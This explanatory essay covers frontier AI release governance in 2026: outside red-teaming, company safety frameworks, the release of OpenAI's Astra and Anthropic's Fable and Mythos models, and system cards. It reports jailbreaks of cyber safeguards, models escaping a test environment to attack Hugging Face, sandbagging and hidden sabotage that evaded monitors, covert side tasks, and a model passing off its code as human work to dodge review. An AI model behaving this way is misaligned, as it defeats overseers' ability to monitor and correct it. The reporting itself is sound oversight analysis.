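AISI took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards before the launch in April 2026 and reported that its own external red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did use outsiders to check the fix, but AISI was the obvious choice for that check because it had broken the earlier safeguards.

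The outside cyber tests of Astra were less alarming than OpenAI's own. Astra solved 86 of the 226 hacking challenges in Irregular's hardest suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, and after 12 more it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI put the model in its highest cyber risk category, Critical, and strengthened the safeguards. Company staff can have more time and computing power than any outsider, so outside tests work better as an addition to company tests than as a replacement.

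AISI's results did not delay Astra's release. Besides the simulated attacks, AISI found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems without writing down any reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors depend on reading written reasoning. The typical length of problem it could solve this way rose from 3.6 minutes to 30.9. OpenAI published these findings, conceded that its own tests also showed the model had become harder to monitor, and launched while AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the attacks.

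With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the outside testers mostly agreed with Anthropic. METR judged that the model would speed up researchers but probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into pieces that each looked harmless. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests and that weaker models could probably do as well alone. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging for itself whether the testers had found a fault.

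The GPT-5.5 jailbreak had the clearest effect of these findings, changing the safeguards but not stopping the launch. A government can do more than a tester. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government cited security concerns when it asked for GPT-5.6 to be limited to vetted partners, and that this was its first such request before a launch.

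### Whether the US or the UK tests first

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI had tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations. Government researchers had also seen unfinished models and internal security information in previous work with Anthropic, and their findings had helped the company improve its defences. Ticong found no explanation for the change. OpenAI gave AISI early access to Astra, which came out the same week.

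On 25 September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the official reason was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. An official quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) said more bluntly, "Because they're American companies." The request fitted a June executive order under which, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains, the US government would get a voluntary preview before any other trusted partner.

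The security argument has some force, because US agencies have good reason to want first access to a model that can find unknown flaws in software they use. But if AISI has to wait in a queue, it loses time before launch, when its findings are most useful. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have endangered Americans too, and British testers found it while OpenAI could still respond.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). No report establishes that the request caused AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's pause in external cyber tests is another possible explanation. The reversal allows American companies to share models with AISI but does not require it, so AISI still depends on their willingness.

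### Terms that limit independence

METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR may have learned more by accepting the condition, but readers cannot know whether the approval process changed the report. Legal review can protect trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team should have a say in a safety finding.

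METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 appeared in Anthropic's system card. They drew partly on a source that METR could not disclose, and METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. The assessment was not an audit of Anthropic's decision, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

Providers also choose most of their testers and set the dates. OpenAI prefers to work with the same red-teaming firms over several launches because they learn its policies and develop better attacks. This is sensible, but a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid disputes. OpenAI also keeps parts of its safeguards report private because attackers could use the details. That justifies removing a working jailbreak from a public report, but not hiding that a tester found one. A contract could let the provider delete specific secrets while leaving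 the tester free to publish its conclusions.

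## Deciding whether, and to whom, to release

After the tests, the provider can approve the model for everyone, restrict it to certain customers or uses, delay it while staff improve the safeguards, or refuse to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework for making this choice when a model has very dangerous abilities. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

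### Where the companies set their thresholds

The frameworks deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A furniture shop's assistant that writes scam emails falls far below this threshold, so OpenAI has to catch such faults through its other safety measures.

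OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. The table compares them with the main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Risk | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human help | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm |
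| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| AI research | Equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates the research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speeds up AI progress substantially; a higher level fully automates any research team's work at similar cost |

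OpenAI requires a model at its High level to have adequate safeguards before customers get it, and a model at its Critical level to have them while it is still being developed. For biology, Anthropic's known-weapons and novel-weapons thresholds correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

Google has a threshold for manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations. The same worrying test result could therefore delay a launch at Google without affecting OpenAI's threshold decision.

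OpenAI and Google both measure how much a model could help someone cause harm by comparing it with what people could do without today's AI. OpenAI compares its biology results with the tools available in 2021, and Google's baseline excludes generative AI. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a competitor already sells a model with the same ability. The company considers the competitor's model later, when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

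A company can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's models improved their scores on a set of hacking puzzles from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says the company then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. Safeguards take time to build, so this is sensible even if some of the models do not reach that level.

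### From test results to a decision

OpenAI staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper evidence such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

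If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk. The group then recommends release, requests more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that customers will not misuse a model: that users cannot get dangerous help from it, that monitoring will catch them before they do much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. Release decisions are often about who gets the model because a company that cannot yet show that its filters would stop a determined criminal may still be able to argue that a few dozen security firms can be trusted.

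Google lists what it may consider when it estimates the residual risk of misuse:

- how well the safeguards work
- how many people will get the model
- what other public models can do, and how well protected they are
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and with what results

Google also requires a *safety case* when a model exceeds one of its critical thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that justifies releasing a model to 50 hospitals may not justify releasing it to the public.

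Neither OpenAI nor Google sets a numerical limit on residual risk. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, and Google asks whether it is "acceptable". Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Two careful people could read the same report and decide differently, so it matters who makes the decision and who appointed them.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

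| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write reports on abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
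| Google | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | An "appropriate governance function" | Reviewers can escalate, but the framework names no body |

OpenAI describes its arrangements in the most detail. Its leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, so members depend on the people they advise for reappointment. Leadership also picks the chair, who has the final word within the group. The group has expertise but no veto, because leadership can reject its advice or decide without it.

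OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company put its review of the incident under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so leadership would find it hard to ignore the group without staff noticing. OpenAI promises to give the public its reasons for a release, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

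It is less clear who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in late July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which separate leaders are responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well know their subjects better, but with the work divided, OpenAI relies heavily on Jain to notice when a problem in one area weakens a safeguard in another.

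Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who can elect some of the company's directors. That gives it some independence from management, though being told about a case gives it less power than deciding the case would. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Google's framework has become vaguer about who approves the response to a worrying test result. The 2025 version gave three councils as examples of bodies that might do so, including one devoted to the safety of very advanced AI. The governance section of the April 2026 version is a single paragraph and names none. Google may still use the same councils, but an outsider cannot tell from the framework who would be accountable for a bad decision.

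At OpenAI, and at Anthropic under its 2025 policy, the chief executive takes part in the final release decision and is also responsible for revenue and keeping up with competitors. A single named decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee, but the arrangement still depends on a board that learns about disagreements before launch and is willing to act on them.

### Checks before internal use, a preview and general sale

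Employees usually start using a model well before customers do. This used to look fairly safe because a company can vet its staff. It is less safe once the model can run code on the company's systems for hours, because a *misaligned* model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) can do damage even if no user is malicious.

| Stage | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | High cyber ability: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use. Critical ability: safeguards during development | Acceptable residual risk before high-risk use of a model that has reached an AI-research or stealth threshold |
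| Preview | The same standard as any external release, but vetting users can count as a safeguard | Staff may skip the full ability assessment for a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk |
| General sale | Safeguards good enough for the general public | A full ability assessment for a new frontier model and, if it has reached a threshold, acceptable residual risk |

Google's stealth threshold covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google does not require extra safeguards against misuse before internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with dishonest employees. That is reasonable as long as the company addresses the model's own behaviour separately, which is the purpose of the stealth threshold.

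OpenAI tightened its internal checks after the Hugging Face incident. Staff must now test the alignment of Astra and similar models before using them internally, and a bad result blocks that use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra's agents needed to break into a browser, but long enough to copy or delete many files.

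The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. By November, it covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

OpenAI had already used this approach on the long-running model it withdrew from some staff and later restored. Its models had become worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, so OpenAI trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. Mowshowitz praised the pause and the decision to publish the details, but did not accept monitoring as a lasting solution for a model that will break restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which supports that objection because the monitors read that reasoning.

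### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. The company also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously agreed to slow one of its own models because of cyber risk.

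On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and released the model on 3 September.

The evidence for the Critical label was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser's code engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. During this test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led exercises, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's definition requires success against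 "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few, so the company seems to have applied the label before it had overwhelming proof.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards worked against malicious users and against the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a headline result for each:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disguised requests for forbidden cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
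| Tried to reach off-limits systems during a hacking exercise | 56% of trials | 0% of trials |

The share of disguised requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI still needs its filters and its checks on users' accounts, because some requests succeed and an attacker can try many times. The average also does not measure how dangerous the successful requests were.

The result on off-limits systems comes from the planted targets described earlier, for which OpenAI's system card gives 55.4% for Sol. OpenAI ran those trials without the safeguards in customers' versions, so the result is evidence about the model's own tendencies. But OpenAI designed the test around the Hugging Face incident, and the AI Security Institute saw attacks in its own exercise. Astra's score of zero is therefore better evidence that it will not repeat that incident than that it will stay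 within bounds everywhere.

OpenAI's other protection against misaligned behaviour was monitoring, which it extended to every customer's use of Astra with tools. It warned customers to expect some false alarms. If the furniture shop's assistant ran on Astra and the monitor wrongly flagged an order lookup as unauthorised access, the task would stop, because the shop uses the paid interface. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue.

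Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI replied that the model did these things mainly when told to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count could mean that Astra behaved better or that it was better at hiding misbehaviour.

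OpenAI released the general model widely but initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework describes in detail what the High standard requires, but has no equivalent description for Critical. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

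OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August under the stricter controls, so it did not halt all development. The two-week training pause is also weaker evidence of compliance than it appears, because OpenAI began it in response to the Hugging Face incident, before concluding that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI can make a reasonable defence. On 7 August it knew only that Astra might be Critical. For a model OpenAI merely expects to reach that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards but does not mention a halt. By the time OpenAI formally labelled Astra Critical on 1 September, it had introduced isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and constant monitoring. If those measures amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing. The framework does not require it to publish the standard before it continues.

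That defence makes the rule rather weak. OpenAI decided when the label applied, wrote the standard while preparing the launch, and then judged its own compliance. Outsiders cannot compare Astra's safeguards with a Critical standard because OpenAI has not published one in its framework. OpenAI still stopped work that lacked adequate controls and delayed the release, which was much of the rule's purpose. On the public evidence, it followed that purpose better than the rule's wording, and a strict reader could fairly call the continued training a breach.

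A rewritten framework would settle what the standard is. OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of it dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines and said a framework was still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

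OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December, three months after Astra's release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, but the older framework still governs the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The delay matters beyond cyberattacks because the same instruction to halt applies to biology and to AI that automates AI research.

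### Claude Mythos Preview and the model with two configurations

Anthropic dealt with a similar cyber risk in April 2026 by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This let defenders look for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The company said then that it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it had built safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

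In June Anthropic judged that the safeguards were ready and sold the successor in two configurations at the same price. The general public got Fable 5, and the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cyber filters. Besides cyberattacks, Fable's filters covered biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter catches a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

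Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between customers. A furniture shop would hardly notice them, while the older model would answer most of a biologist's work questions. Anthropic had earlier blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the filter partly because the new models could predict how changes to a harmless virus would affect its outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

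The company planned another programme to give approved biologists Fable without the biology filters but with the cyber filters still on. This is a sensible refinement, because a biologist who needs help with viruses has no obvious need for help with hacking.

The two-configuration release depends heavily on the filters. Every Fable customer uses a model with Mythos-level abilities, so anyone who finds a universal jailbreak gets much of what Anthropic meant only for vetted partners. Before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty programme and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic launched anyway. It reasoned that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, but could make them slow and expensive enough that it would detect them before many people used them. It began keeping all traffic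 for 30 days partly to help with this detection.

Mythos Preview needed such filters less because Anthropic knew who its users were. It is hard to know millions of customers that well, and even a vetted partner can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Restricting access reduces the number of people a company has to trust, but the company still needs to monitor what they do.

### Relaxing the rules when rivals do

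A company that delays a model or adds strict filters may lose customers to one that does neither. All three developers have allowed for this in their rules, in different ways.

An explicit clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra.

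Google instead considers rivals' models in its ordinary estimate of risk. If a similar public model has weaker protection, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little danger. It can also accept weaker security for the weights if other companies' models with similar abilities are no better secured. Google does not promise to announce when it relies on this reasoning, so outsiders would find such reliance harder to detect than a change under OpenAI's clause.

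METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed commitments to halt development when safeguards lag behind as a standard feature. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its power to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections.

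The case for such clauses is strongest when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a strict filter on another model prevents few attacks and still blocks honest security staff. A careful company that falls far behind may also lose its influence over customers, governments and industry practice.

The argument is much weaker for misalignment. If a company's model escapes its test environment and damages other people's systems, a rival's weak safeguards do not reduce the harm. Google's framework partly reflects this difference, since it includes rivals' models in its assessment of misuse but does not list them as a factor for misalignment or AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all its risk categories, including AI that improves itself.

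Even for misuse, a company has a commercial reason to judge its rivals harshly, and it can rarely inspect their safeguards from the inside. Weaker safeguards can also spread between companies. If one developer has weak filters and a second lowers its own to just above that level, a third has two competitors with weak filters and a better excuse to follow. OpenAI's conditions would slow this spread, because the company would have to announce each step and keep its safeguards stronger than those of the weakest competitor. They would not stop it, because the weakest competitor's safeguards may be so poor that exceeding them does not make a company safe.

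OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and still released the model in the same week as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. This is limited evidence that a leading company can delay development briefly without falling behind, but we can infer little from it about a six-month pause.

It would be better if competitors accepted the same limits, so that none needed an exception. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called in October for joint action by the leading developers, backed by governments. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) noted that the company did not specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to do to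 pass it.

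## Writing the documents that accompany a release

By launch day, a provider's staff have far more evidence about a model than anyone outside will read. They sort it into several documents for readers with different needs.

| Document | Main readers | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and safeguards reports | The people deciding on release | Give the evidence for and against release | Before the decision |
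| System card | The public | Report one model's tests, safeguards and release decision | At launch |
| Risk report | The public and outside reviewers | Assess the danger from all the company's models together | Periodically |
| Compliance framework | Regulators | Describe how the company meets its legal duties | Revised as rules and practices change |
| Usage policy and technical guides | Customers | List forbidden uses and explain how to use the model well | Revised as needed |

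Companies usually don't publish the internal reports. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight public release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and noted that a company can publish a long card without releasing the evidence that matters most to a decision.

A system card and a risk report need to be read together. Anthropic published the first risk report under its rewritten policy in February 2026, and the August report describes its models and safeguards as of 15 July. The September card for Mythos 5.1 is partly an update to the August report, so someone who read only the card would miss most of the original argument. In the card's alignment section, Anthropic mostly goes through the report's numbered claims and explains which ones the new model affects. One claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos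 5.1 completed hidden side tasks undetected in up to 22% of attempts on one test, compared with 15% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the claim, partly because it now uses a stronger monitor.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice, and also has its own risk tiers. Mythos 5.1 is in the lower of two cyber tiers, which is for models that help with known attack methods but still need people to complete large operations. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, as well as incident response.

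The furniture shop mainly needs the usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and extra requirements for high-risk ones. It may also want the plain-language summaries of system cards that Anthropic (2026) publishes on its Transparency Hub. The summary for Haiku 5.5, a small model that a shop might well rent, explains prompt injection using an email with hidden text. It reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% against the previous Haiku.

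Technical guides focus on good results, which can conflict with safety. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes launch advice to consider removing old instructions if the model performs better without them. A business that follows this advice should check that it keeps any instructions for helping customers in distress.

### From a short card to 300 pages

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that describes a trained model, its intended uses, the data used to evaluate it and any ethical concerns. They published the proposal as a paper in 2019.

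OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 was harder to write, because the company had to explain why it was releasing a model with known risks. OpenAI admitted in the card that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle. The GPT-4o card added a scorecard that rated the model's overall risk as medium because of its ability to persuade. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 was 124 pages long and connected its tests to thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages, and its alignment assessment is almost as long as the whole Claude 4 card.

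The extra pages contain a lot of real evidence, but they also make it easier to overlook a weak step in the argument. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google instead divided the material between a short card, a report on its safety thresholds and a supplement on methods. Samadi thinks this can be clearer than one long document if readers can find all the parts. But people may pass around the short card and never see the evidence behind it.

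### What to look for in a card

A good card lets an outsider follow the company's reasoning from a test result to the release decision. It should state which version of the model the company tested, since the released version may behave differently. OpenAI's card for o1, an early reasoning model, said its results came from a near-final version. It also described the results of its danger tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more.

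Test conditions are especially important in comparisons with people. In Dyno's test of designing RNA sequences, people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The models had two hours of computer use, a graphics processor and a budget of a million tokens (small pieces of text). In a second version, each model had 24 hours and could read eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Anthropic left the human scores out of that comparison because the people had received no such help, and including their scores would have made the models look better by comparison than they were.

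The card should also include margins of error and state where the company is unsure. An overall label such as "medium" is easy to remember, but readers can learn little from it about how firm the judgement is.

Finally, the card should explain the decision. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its weapons threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter protections. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model rated the chemical and biological risk as probably high before safeguards and acceptable after them. Giving both ratings separates what the model can do from the risk of the product, but it also means that readers need good evidence that the safeguards work.

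Readers who compare cards from different dates should check that the thresholds are the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such groups significant help, so the new wording affects whether they meet the threshold.

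### Checking one claim

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably comes from automation. Anthropic addresses the second condition in the September card, where it concludes that it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

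Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into an index of ability, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 (margin of error 158.20 to 169.00), Mythos 5 scores 159.46, and Opus 5 160.73. The margins overlap heavily, so a reader can reasonably agree that the new model is a small step forward. But outsiders cannot reproduce the index. Anthropic adapted it from a public one by the research group Epoch AI, uses internal benchmark results, and recalculates every score when it adds new models.

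Most of the other evidence is private, including the staff experience Anthropic relies on. In June, Anthropic gave five examples of Mythos 5's failings to support its judgement that the model could not replace its researchers. In one, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The September card describes such failings only in general terms.

Anthropic discussed its direct measures of research speed in its August risk report but redacted many of them from the public version. METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. Publicly, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that was less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x.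 METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The card's claim may still be correct, because 1.97 is less than two and the claim concerns a speed-up that is both sustained and due to AI. Anthropic also disclosed that it was seeing early signs of acceleration and was less confident than before. But the public could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold, which is probably what a reader would most want to know.

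### Late and missing cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. It published a short card later that month.

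Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and in April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Critics complained that Meta's safety report for Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

In July 2023 Google and other leading companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google marketed Gemini 2.5 Pro in terms that put it within that promise. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the wording better, but the promise then leaves out models that many businesses are likely to use. A business like the furniture shop has little need for the most powerful model and may well rent a cheaper one.

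A late card is less useful, even if it is thorough, because by then customers have started building on the model and outside experts have lost the chance to raise problems before people depend on it.

Practice has improved since then, and California and the EU now require some of this reporting. Anthropic publishes a card with each model release, even for Haiku 5.5, whose biology abilities it checked only with automated tests because the model was well behind the company's best. A shorter review seems sensible for smaller models, since it still gives customers something to read. Meta's report on Muse Spark was the most extensive single document in Samadi's comparison.

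### Corrections after launch

Companies write cards to a launch deadline, and some are published with mistakes. The day after publishing its card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the group's latest report.

Anthropic then revised the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card twice in June. Some charts had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", which was confusing because the names indicate different safeguards. The summary also described the risk from misalignment as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after launch. The mistake overstated Anthropic's estimate of the risk, but one that understated it could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

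One of the June revisions reflected a change to the product. The original card described safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop frontier language models and, unlike the other new safeguards, would "not be visible to the user". Two days later, Anthropic replaced them with a filter that passes such requests to an Opus model, and rewrote the card to match. The card has a dated list of changes at the front, so readers can distinguish a corrected mistake from a new policy. Without that list, customers might never have learned about the original plan.

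### Redactions and the reasons for them

In a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text from the public version. Some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The company let METR and an internal review team read the full text and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

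Anthropic gave a different reason for redacting METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot easily judge this reason, because the same redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's lead. A research secret might help a less careful company build something dangerous, but it is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

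The terms for reviewers have improved somewhat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it removed nothing. In the November reviews, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions they are taking on trust, though they still can't check them.

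Reviewers can also get a company to change its document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

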